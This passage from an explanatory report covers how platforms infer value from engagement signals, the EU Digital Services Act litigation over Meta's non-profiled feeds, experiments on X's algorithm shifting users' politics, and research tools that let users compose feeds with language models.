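| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| More than 20 seconds on the tweet | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The first version is wrong because it can give a negative probability. In the invented example, suppose that another 300 people press "See less often" without clicking. Dissatisfied people then press it 500 times in 50,000, or 1% of the time. Someone who didn't separate the people who clicked from those who did not would use this 1% as r and infer that the value of a click is 1 − 2/1 = −1.

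The third version also captured combinations that a weighted sum of separate actions would miss. The probability of value was 0.91 if someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, but 0.64 if they clicked it in the notifications tab and then stayed just as long. In the second case, the person was already using Twitter, so the notification deserves less credit for the time they spent there.

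The high figure for replies may be too high. People who answer a tweet in anger may not press "See less often", perhaps because they have already voiced their objection. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 replies in the example came from people who did not value the tweet, and that only 2% of them pressed the button, compared with 5% of dissatisfied people in general. Twitter would count 10 presses and infer that 80% of repliers valued the tweet, when the true figure was 50%. X's former head of product later said that predicting replies was the largest source of ragebait in its feed. Replies to notifications may be friendlier, but if they were not, the method could not have detected the problem.

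The anchor may also be less reliable than it looks. Someone might enjoy a tweet but press "See less often" because they don't want phone notifications about tweets like it. Other users may not know about the button, and if they like or reply at different rates from those who do, the inferred values will be inaccurate.

The assumption that people value half of the chosen notifications is also a guess. If they valued only 40%, the example would give 52% for clicks, 76% for replies and 88% for likes, which changes the percentages but not their order. It would be a harder problem if Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks, because people would then click more on its choices than on random notifications for reasons unrelated to value, and those clicks would still be counted as evidence of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a rough heuristic that needs care.

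They judged the three versions mainly by whether the results made sense, for instance whether a like counted for more than a click. This revealed flaws in the first two versions, but it can't confirm the third, because they chose it for matching their expectations. They suggest comparing its results with survey answers about which tweets people value, which could show whether those expectations were right.

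## Turning personalised ranking off

Pressing "Not interested" changes only some of the predictions behind a feed. Some services also let users turn the predictions off. Users then get either a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, or another feed that does not use their past behaviour.

Instagram added chronological feeds in March 2022. Users could tap the word "Instagram" at the top of the home page and choose Following, for everyone they followed, or Favorites, for a shorter list they had picked (Meta, *Two New Ways to Control Your Instagram Feed*, 2022). The ordinary feed remained, and Meta planned to add more recommended posts to it. European law now requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative of this kind, and the main court case about this requirement has concerned how long the user's choice should last.

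### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers more than one way of ranking, Article 27(3) also requires it to let users select and change their preferred option at any time. This control must be directly and easily accessible in the part of the service where the ranking takes place.

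Article 27 does not require platforms to offer an alternative. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains profiling in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) as automated personalisation that uses patterns in a person's data or behaviour. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of what the law means for advertising, argues that Article 38 also covers advertisements because recommender systems select them too. Article 25 separately bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, which are often called dark patterns.

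None of these articles requires a chronological feed. TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*, whereas Instagram's depends on whom the user follows. A popularity ranking involves no profiling, but it still rewards engagement, and it reflects the user's own wishes even less than the feed it replaces. The law also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default.

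### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and three other organisations complained about Instagram and Facebook to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because its European subsidiary is in Dublin. In the complaint, available from the German civil rights group GFF (2025), they objected that Meta had made the alternative feed counter-intuitive to choose and did not let users set it as their default.

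Dutch parliamentary elections were due on October 29, so in September Bits of Freedom also sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure that leads to a provisional ruling. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Bits of Freedom argued that the alternative feed was hard to reach and that the apps switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved to another section. It also argued that people who chose the alternative got a different interface that lacked essential functions.

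The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. It reasoned that people have to actively select the feed without profiling, so merely moving around the app can't count as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. It also reasoned that having to choose again at every visit tires people of choosing and infringes their autonomy. The judge said the purpose of the DSA is to give users "genuine autonomy, freedom of choice, and control" over how information reaches them (quoted in Bits of Freedom, 2025).

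The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) restates the two orders that followed. Meta had to preserve a user's choice when the user changed sections or closed and reopened the app. It also had to make the alternative directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on the home page of Instagram's Android app, and in the Reels sections of both services. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million.

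The court made no order about the missing functions because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. Even so, if people lose useful features by leaving the profiled feed, some will stay to keep them, and their staying is no evidence that they like the ranking.

A setting that resets distorts the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a group of people want the chronological feed and open the app ten times a day, but remember to select it only twice. They will use the profiled feed in 80% of their sessions. An analyst who treats the company's usage records as revealed preferences will conclude that even people who know about the alternative mostly prefer the profiled feed. If the app saved their choice, the same people would use the chronological feed almost all the time.

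Meta argued that any order should last only until the election, and also that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that together, these arguments would have meant Meta never had to comply. On October 28, the day before the election, the Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on January 6, 2026, too late for the election that had made the case urgent. The changes took just over three months, about half of Meta's lowest estimate, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March while the company dealt with technical problems.

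### The appeal and the position in 2026

Meta appealed, but withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). On March 10, 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court did not reconsider whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta no longer disputed this in the appeal. Meta still disagrees with the finding and told the court it would contest the finding in full proceedings.

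In Instagram's iPhone app, users reach the alternative through a small "v" beside the words "For You". Bits of Freedom objected that this was too obscure, but the court rejected the objection, finding it plausible that people recognise the symbol as a dropdown menu. A test with users would have been better evidence, since many people don't know about YouTube's rejection buttons.

In May, Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom to have influence across the EU, while a ruling for Meta could allow the old design to return in the Netherlands.

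The Dutch orders apply only in the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the four organisations behind the Irish complaint. A decision by the Irish regulator could force changes across the EU. In May 2026, 13 months after the complaint, the regulator opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram under Articles 27(3) and 25(1). It can fine Meta up to 6% of turnover.

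Meta asked Ireland's High Court to stop both investigations, partly on the ground that the regulator is investigating the American parent company when only the Irish subsidiary provides the two services in the EU (Echo Live, *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*). Elon Musk and X's holding company made much the same argument against an investigation of X's complaints procedure and lost in November 2026. They can raise the issue again if the investigation goes against them (Irish Legal News, *High Court*). The judge intended the ruling as a "form of lead judgment" that would shorten the judgments in other cases (The Irish Times, *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation*, 2026), so Meta's challenge now looks weaker.

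The European Commission, which shares responsibility for supervising the largest platforms, had not explained by July 2026 how a switch should work to satisfy Article 27(3). In an action against Meta on a related subject that month, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to react to companies' designs because companies could easily raise technical objections to any model it proposed.

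Without such guidance, auditors have checked the switches in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares DSA audits by the accounting firm EY. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that the settings had an effect. Meta's auditors inspected the interface and found the option "directly and easily accessible", but the Dutch court found that it was not in several parts of the apps. Neither check would catch a setting that works when someone selects it but resets before their next visit.

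### How many people use it

In a 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants said they had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and 76% the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Most controls are used by only a few percent of users, far below that 24%. X displayed the two feeds as tabs, so switching was easy.

However, the figure covers only Americans in a survey company's panel who used X at least several times a month, and two thirds of them used it daily. The people on the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, used X more often and were more likely to have a degree. They were also more likely to use it for hard news (73% against 68%). The share may well have been lower among all X users.

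X's figure also can't be applied to Facebook or Instagram, where the choice did not last. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on how often people use recommender controls, including the switch to a feed without profiling. Meta could study the effect of the change in the Netherlands by comparing use of the alternative feed there before and after January 2026 with use over the same period in a neighbouring country where the setting still resets.

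### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The Dutch court treated the switch as a matter of autonomy, so it did not have to decide whether people are better off with a chronological feed. Experiments have examined how the switch affects people's use of a platform and their political views.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. They published the results in *Science* in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users engaged less with the platforms and the political content in their feeds changed substantially, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably.

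The experiment tested only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed, so its results do not establish that ranking has little influence on political views. If the ranking had already changed people's opinions or the accounts they followed, those changes could have persisted after they stopped using it. To detect that, researchers would also need to switch the ranked feed on for people who were not yet using it.

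### Switching in both directions on X

X's two tabs let researchers run such a test without the company's help. Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. They paid $2.50 to participants who used the assigned feed and came back for the final survey, which 4,965 people completed. About 85% reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time.

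The design produced two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological one with those who stayed. The table gives the results for all four groups, with their sizes in the column headings. (Fewer people answered the question about Zelensky or shared their account names.)

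| | Stayed chronological (626) | Switched to algorithm (580) | Stayed on algorithm (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share Republicans' policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
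| Don't have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had used the algorithm all along.

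Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21, on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. The effect is small, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The groups in that comparison were three times as large, so the experiment would probably have detected a reversal of 0.12.

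Turning the algorithm on also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither change affected how satisfied people were with their lives, which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

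To find out what the algorithm was doing, the researchers had some participants install a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts from each of their feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
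| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm favoured popular posts. Those it showed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It showed less than half as much from news organisations and more from activists on both sides. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the political shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention. He argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the most engaging political posts on X happened to be conservative at the time, and that the same kind of ranking might favour other views elsewhere.

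The findings come from active American users in the summer of 2023. X has since replaced its ranking model, so the algorithm may no longer promote the same posts. But turning the algorithm on could have a different effect from turning it off on any platform where a recommender shows people accounts they can follow.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off changed so little because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The algorithmic feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and they decide to follow some of them. Posts from those accounts still appear when they switch to the chronological feed.

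In a chronological feed, the share of posts that come from conservative accounts depends only on whom the user follows and how often those accounts post:

conservative share = posts by followed conservative accounts / posts by all followed accounts

Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that all post equally often, and 15 of them are conservative, so conservative accounts supply 15% of the posts in their chronological feed. After some weeks with the algorithm, they have followed another 12 conservative accounts, which raises the share to 27/112, or about 24%. Turning the algorithm off leaves it at 24%. To get back to 15%, they would have to unfollow the 12 accounts.

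The example's percentages are close to those in the experiment. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had stayed off it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group's feeds, a relative increase of 60%. People who had switched were also more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

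This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow, which was the worry about the baseline in Milli and colleagues' audit. It is weaker evidence that the accounts people follow explain why their opinions didn't change back. No participant was assigned to turn the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence by comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may be easier to influence with new content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics and found the same pattern, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

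Opinions can also last without reinforcement from the feed, as when someone continues to distrust a politician without seeing daily posts about them. An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed and, for a random half, also restoring the list of accounts they followed before they used the algorithm. If only that half changed their views, the changes to the follow list would explain why the other half's views lasted.

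Whichever explanation is right, opting out late stops the algorithm from choosing today's posts but does not undo its earlier influence. The Dutch orders protect a choice once a user has made it, but most people will have spent years with the default by then. Platforms could avoid this for new users by asking which feed they want when they open an account. When existing users switch, a platform could list the accounts they first found through recommendations and offer to unfollow any they no longer want.

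Many people would keep following most of these accounts. They chose them, and finding new people to follow is one of the main benefits of a recommender. The follows are a problem only if people would reject them on reflection, and participants in the experiment were not asked about this.

### A clear instruction with little information

Turning personalised ranking off is easier to understand and check than using "Not interested". Users know what "newest first" means, and they can see from the times on the posts whether the platform has applied it. They don't have to guess which of their actions affected their recommendations. The setting also overrides any prediction of clicks or replies. If it persists, users only have to choose it once instead of pressing a button repeatedly.

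A chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often. If someone follows 20 friends who each post every other day and one newspaper that posts 40 times a day, the friends produce 10 posts a day between them and the newspaper fills 80% of the feed. This person may care most about the friends, but the only way to see more of them is to unfollow the newspaper. A ranked feed could learn to put the friends first.

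The platform also learns very little from people's use of the switch. They might use it because they are tired of angry posts, don't want a company to analyse their behaviour, keep missing their friends' news or spend too much time on the app. These complaints call for different remedies, but the platform receives the same signal for each. Giving less weight to replies in the ranking might satisfy someone tired of angry posts, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to profiling. It is no easier to work out why other people leave the switch alone.

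If users can only turn personalised ranking on or off, they have to accept or reject everything it does. Someone who values its suggestions but hates the political content it promotes can't keep the suggestions without that content, unless the service lets them choose among many feeds or build their own.

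## Feeds composed by users

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users build their own feeds and subscribe to feeds built by others. Outside programs can fetch public posts and supply feeds through its open interface, so anyone who can run such a program can decide which posts a feed contains and in what order. People who don't write code can use tools such as SkyFeed and Graze, which assemble a feed from ready-made rules about topics, keywords, authors or emotional tone. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are available and that some have tens of thousands of users. These figures don't show what share of Bluesky's users read a custom feed or have built one.

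When users can share feeds, one keen astronomer can build a good astronomy feed and thousands of others only have to choose it. They then rely on the builder's judgement instead of the platform's, but they can switch to another feed without leaving the network. Popowski and colleagues warn that someone could also publish a feed that directs harassers to members of a vulnerable group by gathering their posts, including posts from small accounts that expected few readers.

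Someone building a feed still has to express what they want in a form a program can calculate. Keywords are a poor way to find kind posts, for example, because kind posts seldom contain the word "kind". Language models can judge what a post expresses, so several research teams have used them to let people compose feeds using criteria other than keywords.

### Sliders for values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that reorders a person's X feed by the same 19 values with which Epstein and colleagues had found that X's feed departs from its users' values. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and gives it a label from 0 to 6 for every value. A 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value, and a 0 means that it doesn't support it. The user has a slider for each value, which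 runs from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more) in steps of 0.25. The system multiplies each label by the user's weight and adds up the products:

score(u, i) = w₁(u) · v₁(i) + w₂(u) · v₂(i) + … + w₁₉(u) · v₁₉(i)

Here v₁(i) is the label of post i for the first value, and w₁(u) is the weight user u gives to that value. Posts with the same score stay in X's original order.

This is the same kind of sum that platforms use for their own ranking scores, but the user sets the weights instead of the company, and it uses descriptions of the post instead of predictions of what the user will do.

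Suppose someone wants to see a lot of caring, some achievement and as little as possible about power, and leaves the other 16 sliders at 0. (The labels are invented.)

| | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (weight 0.5) | Power (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: a manager announces a promotion and thanks the team | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 + 2.5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Post B: a neighbour organises meals for a sick friend | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |

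Post B ranks higher. If the user moves the achievement slider to 1, post A scores 2 + 5 − 2 = 5 and overtakes it. The user may only have wanted a little more news of colleagues' successes, but this setting makes a point of achievement count as much as a point of caring. People seldom think about how much of one value they would trade for another, so they may have to try several settings before they find one they like.

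The scale also gives the same score to a post that attacks a value and a post that has nothing to do with it. For example, a post that mocks compassion and a weather forecast both get a 0 for caring.

### Whether people recognise their own settings

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people notice a difference when a feed is ranked by one value. In March 2025 they recruited 141 American users of X and used a questionnaire to identify each person's most important values. In each of four rounds, they took about 270 posts from the person's For You feed and ranked them by one of these values. They showed the person the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which, and asked which feed contained more of the value.

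Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 37% were right in all four rounds, which only 6% (0.5⁴) would manage by chance. How well participants recognised a value varied widely by value. The success rate was about 90% for caring, 62% for "self-directed actions" (the freedom to decide what one does), and 47%, no better than a guess, for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others).

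In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders themselves while watching the feed change. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. The researchers then applied each person's settings to new posts and repeated the side-by-side test. People who had changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had changed more than one. Changing more than two made little further difference. When several values affect the ranking, posts can reach the top for different reasons, so the feed no longer has one obvious theme.

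The results were similar when the researchers compared the value-ranked feed with a randomly shuffled one, so participants weren't just spotting X's usual order. Neither experiment measured which feed people preferred, though, and people can recognise a feed without wanting to read it.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two rankings in four feeds from each of the 47 people who could move all the sliders. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on 53% of pairs and disagreed on 47%, so they were practically unrelated. For individual feeds, τ ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

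The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation doesn't establish this, since a random order would also be unrelated to X's. X had also already selected all the posts for this user, and that selection could suit the person's values even if its order did not.

The content of the feeds is better evidence. X's ranking gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty. The users' settings increased the presence of values concerned with other people's welfare by 4.47 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.27 points for values such as achievement, wealth and power. The settings also correlated with users' answers to the values questionnaire, at 0.39 on average. A perfect match would be surprising, because someone can think obeying the law is important without wanting to read about it.

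Mistakes in the labels limit how well any setting can work. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. Its labels differed from the average human label by 0.95 points, while one person's label typically differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is about as reliable as a single human reader, but errors of this size can change a ranking. If the model gave post A in the example a 3 for caring and a 1 for power, the post's score would rise from 2.5 to 4.5 and put it ahead of post B. Some of these differences come from readers disagreeing about what a post expresses, and a more accurate model would not remove them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest training separate models for groups of users who read posts differently.

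### A library of 78 values

A list of nineteen values may not include the one a person has in mind. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) assembled a longer list from six existing ones, three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommenders. They started with 145 values, removed those a model could not identify in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together. The remaining 78 include "Wisdom", "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots". For each value the user chooses, a browser extension labels about 70 posts from their X feed as expressing it strongly, weakly or not at all. The extension then reorders the posts with the same kind of weighted sum, which takes five to ten seconds.

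Of 12 people who tried both the library and one of the six shorter lists, ten preferred the library. In a larger experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full library and the others had one shorter list. The 44 had only ten minutes to adjust and read their feeds, but they set weights for an average of about 38 values each, or 49% of the library. They are unlikely to have known what each of those values contributed. In tests, the model correctly judged whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. If that rate holds for the whole library, about seven of the 38 labels on each post would be wrong.

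The longer list did meet some needs. When people with a shorter list named values missing from it, 55 of 84 answers described something that the full library contained. Kolluri and colleagues found that the average weight for "Equality" was 0.50 among people with a short list and 0.07 among those with the library. They suggest that people replaced it with more precise values, such as "Broadminded". But people may also pay less attention to each value when they have 78 to consider.

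Values can have unexpected side effects too. One participant's first settings filled the feed with political posts. The participant had to work out which values might have caused this, and got a noticeably different feed after adjusting them.

### Interviews that find what people leave out

People could describe the feed they want in their own words instead of setting sliders. Popowski and colleagues think custom feeds are not more widespread partly because people describe them badly. They draw on two findings from psychology: people believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for the ideal case while overlooking what could go wrong. Users also expect a feed to work like the ones they know. They name topics but rarely say what to leave out or what makes a post on the topic worth reading. One participant asked for news about "my community"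 without saying where that was.

To find these gaps, Popowski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, interview people about their feed. It asks one question at a time and offers examples to react to. The interview has three stages:

- *Purpose*: what a post should do for the reader, such as teach, amuse or help with a decision.
- *Topics*: which subjects belong in the feed, including borderline ones. Someone who wants posts about science may want astronomy but not human biology.
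- *Qualities*: the tone, level of detail and kinds of sources the person prefers, and anything that would spoil the feed.

After each answer, the person says whether the preference is mild, normal or essential. The model moves to the next stage when it judges that the answers cover the current one. At the end, it writes a detailed description with examples of posts that deserve high and low ratings. The system uses this description to discard irrelevant posts and then rate the rest from 0 to 1.

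In the experiment, 400 people first described a feed with little guidance. About half then took the interview, while the others wrote a second description using written hints to consider purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. The system made a separate feed from each of a person's two descriptions, drawing on up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants rated the top 20 posts in both feeds.

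| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing with hints | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who took the interview liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for the feed from their own first description. Hints alone made no significant difference, and many people who got them wrote almost the same description again. The interview helped most when its questions were about something specific. The person who wanted community news got local stories after saying that they lived in northeast Ohio. A sports fan who had named no sports first got a feed that was mostly about soccer, then a much better one after listing American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

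Some of the preferences that participants expressed may also have come from the interview itself. Participants often repeated the model's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. They also rated the posts from their own first description lower than the other group did, which suggests that the interview had made them harder to please. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly form their preferences during such a conversation. This can help if the questions make people think, but it also gives the model considerable influence over what they ask for. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

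Almost three in ten preferred the feed from their first attempt, often because the interview had made the new one too narrow. Suppose that 40 of the 20,000 posts are about *Star Wars*, and that a fan adds three independent requirements, each met by half of the posts. Only 40 × 0.5³ = 5 posts meet all four requirements, so the other 15 places in the top 20 go to posts that fail at least one, possibly the most important. One participant who had asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions got more unrelated posts after the interview. A larger pool would help, as would a warning that few posts match, which would let the person relax a requirement before seeing the feed.

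### Inspecting, undoing and repairing instructions

People also need to correct instructions that turn out badly. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan built a version of Bluesky in which users compose a feed while reading it. All their instructions go into one list, whether they came from a button beside a post, a filter or a written request. A language model suggests rules and labels posts by topic, but a fixed calculation ranks the posts, so a post's position can be traced to particular entries in the list.

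Seven people tried an early version. Ten people, including two of the seven, later compared three other versions. The simplest had only buttons to ask for more or fewer posts like the one shown. The second added filters, written requests and the visible list. The third also had clickable topics on each post, adjustable weights, explanations and a history of changes.

With the simplest version, seven of the ten participants found that the system had misinterpreted why they pressed a button. One rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. This fits with *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 people thought aloud about posts in their own feeds and judged them in more ways than likes or viewing time can express. The third version of Pilot let users click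 on the part of a post they were reacting to. One participant found a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other.

One participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary term as a keyword, because the filter removed every post that mentioned it. The posts came back when they changed the rule to match by meaning. A filter that wrongly removes only one post in ten leaves no visible trace, so Pilot requires a closer match to exclude a post by meaning than to include one. The third version also marks where it has hidden posts and shows how much each rule affects the feed. One participant discovered that a filter had matched nothing, and said that without this information "you just start piling on filters".

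Users of the third version could pause, edit or delete an entry, or restore the whole list to an earlier state. Across the three versions, five participants repaired a mistake by editing the list and four by resetting or reverting something. Three participants at some point saw what was wrong and knew how to fix it, but decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Two participants pointed out that the explanations covered why a post had appeared but not what changing a rule would do. A preview could show which posts a new rule would remove or move up before the user accepts it. Pilot comes close to this, since it lets users review suggested rules and reorders the feed soon after a change. In the early study, participants said that seeing an immediate effect gave them confidence. This helped most with filters and least with weights, which only change the order of posts. Pilot keeps up to 2,000 posts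 ready for ranking, so it could calculate the feed with and without a rule and show the difference. But a preview covers only the posts available at that moment. If someone blocks the word "strike" to avoid baseball, the rule may look harmless in the preview but later hide posts about a labor strike.

Instructions that work well at first can cause trouble as they accumulate. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the later work of cleaning up instructions that no longer match what the user wants. One participant expected to spoil their own feed by pressing buttons while reading, and to open the list of instructions every couple of days to repair the damage. A system could reduce this work by letting old instructions expire and pointing out contradictions.

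Studies with so few people are useful for discovering problems. If a fault affects one user in five, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one person who meets it. But ten people can't show how common a fault is. Even in a random sample, a result of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 93%. These participants were also far from random, since most worked or studied in science or technology and all had volunteered for a study on customising feeds. They all used the simplest version first, which also makes the comparison between versions less reliable.

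### Echo chambers by choice

People who compose their own feeds could shut out everyone who disagrees with them. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted mostly removed partisan tweets from the other side. Kim and colleagues got a different result when they asked their 20 young adults to compose a feed for an invented person. Participants chose a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative, and said which values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as ranking the same posts by total engagement did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would see more than one kind of content.

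This is weak evidence that people would choose balance for themselves, because it is easier to prescribe opposing views to someone else than to read them every day. The researchers also deliberately included both sides among the 15 posts, so a participant would have had to discard many to produce a one-sided feed. Everyone in the sample had engaged with low-quality news and then given such posts little or no place in their ideal feed, so they may have been more critical of feeds than other people.

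Four of the 20 participants composed feeds that were much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention. Sliders might have served these two better if the system could judge reliability for them.

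To guard against echo chambers, a platform could limit how far users may suppress a value, which is one option Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest. But this would take back some of the control the sliders were meant to give. Many users want more variety anyway and have no way to ask for it. Six of the ten people who compared the versions of Pilot wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions.

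The systems can't fulfil such wishes because they score each post separately. No combination of weights can express "a fifth of my feed should disagree with me", since whether a post helps to meet that target depends on the other posts in the feed. Kolluri and colleagues left "Diversity of Content" out of their library for this reason, and the feeds in Popowski and colleagues' experiment couldn't balance different kinds of posts either. A custom feed could add a final step that reserves every fifth place for an opposing view, much as large platforms use a final step to keep a single topic from filling the screen. Until the tools can do this, a narrow feed may not reflect what its owner wanted.

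### Effort and lasting use

Composing a feed takes effort that many people open social media to avoid. Five of the ten participants in the comparison of Pilot's versions said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one participant said they would rather close the tab and go to Reddit. Another was willing to put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. Goyal and colleagues cite a study of Bonsai, which turns written goals into Bluesky feeds. Bonsai's users liked seeing how their feed worked but found building it harder than using an ordinary one.

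More controls don't always mean more effort. Four participants found a simpler version of Pilot more demanding than a richer one, because they were less sure what their actions would do and had to correct more mistakes. But more participants agreed that the controls interfered with reading in the richer versions (one of ten in the simplest version, three in the second and five in the third). People who took Popowski and colleagues' interview reported slightly less frustration than those who wrote with hints (3.4 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 20), although some complained about waiting for the model's replies. They were also paid $11 for about 40 minutes, while ordinary users would have to spend that time unpaid.

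None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether people would keep using what they had made. The experiments with sliders and interviews each took a single session, the larger test of Alexandria allowed ten minutes, and the sessions comparing versions of Pilot lasted about 75 minutes. Most of the people who compared the Pilot versions predicted that they would use the buttons all the time and open the list every week or two, but people who have just tried something new often overestimate how much they will use it.

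A longer trial could offer people both the composed feed and the platform's own for several months, and record which one they open and how often they revise their instructions. The researchers would also have to ask those who returned to the platform's feed why they did so, since some may have found it better and others may have gone back on impulse.

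## Plain-language requests on Threads, Instagram and Facebook

Building a feed takes more effort than most people will put in. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Meta introduced tools on Threads, Instagram and Facebook that require much less effort. Users can say what they want to see more or less of, in some cases in whole sentences that a language model interprets. But the ranking also uses clicks and viewing time, which can outweigh these requests.

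### What Meta launched

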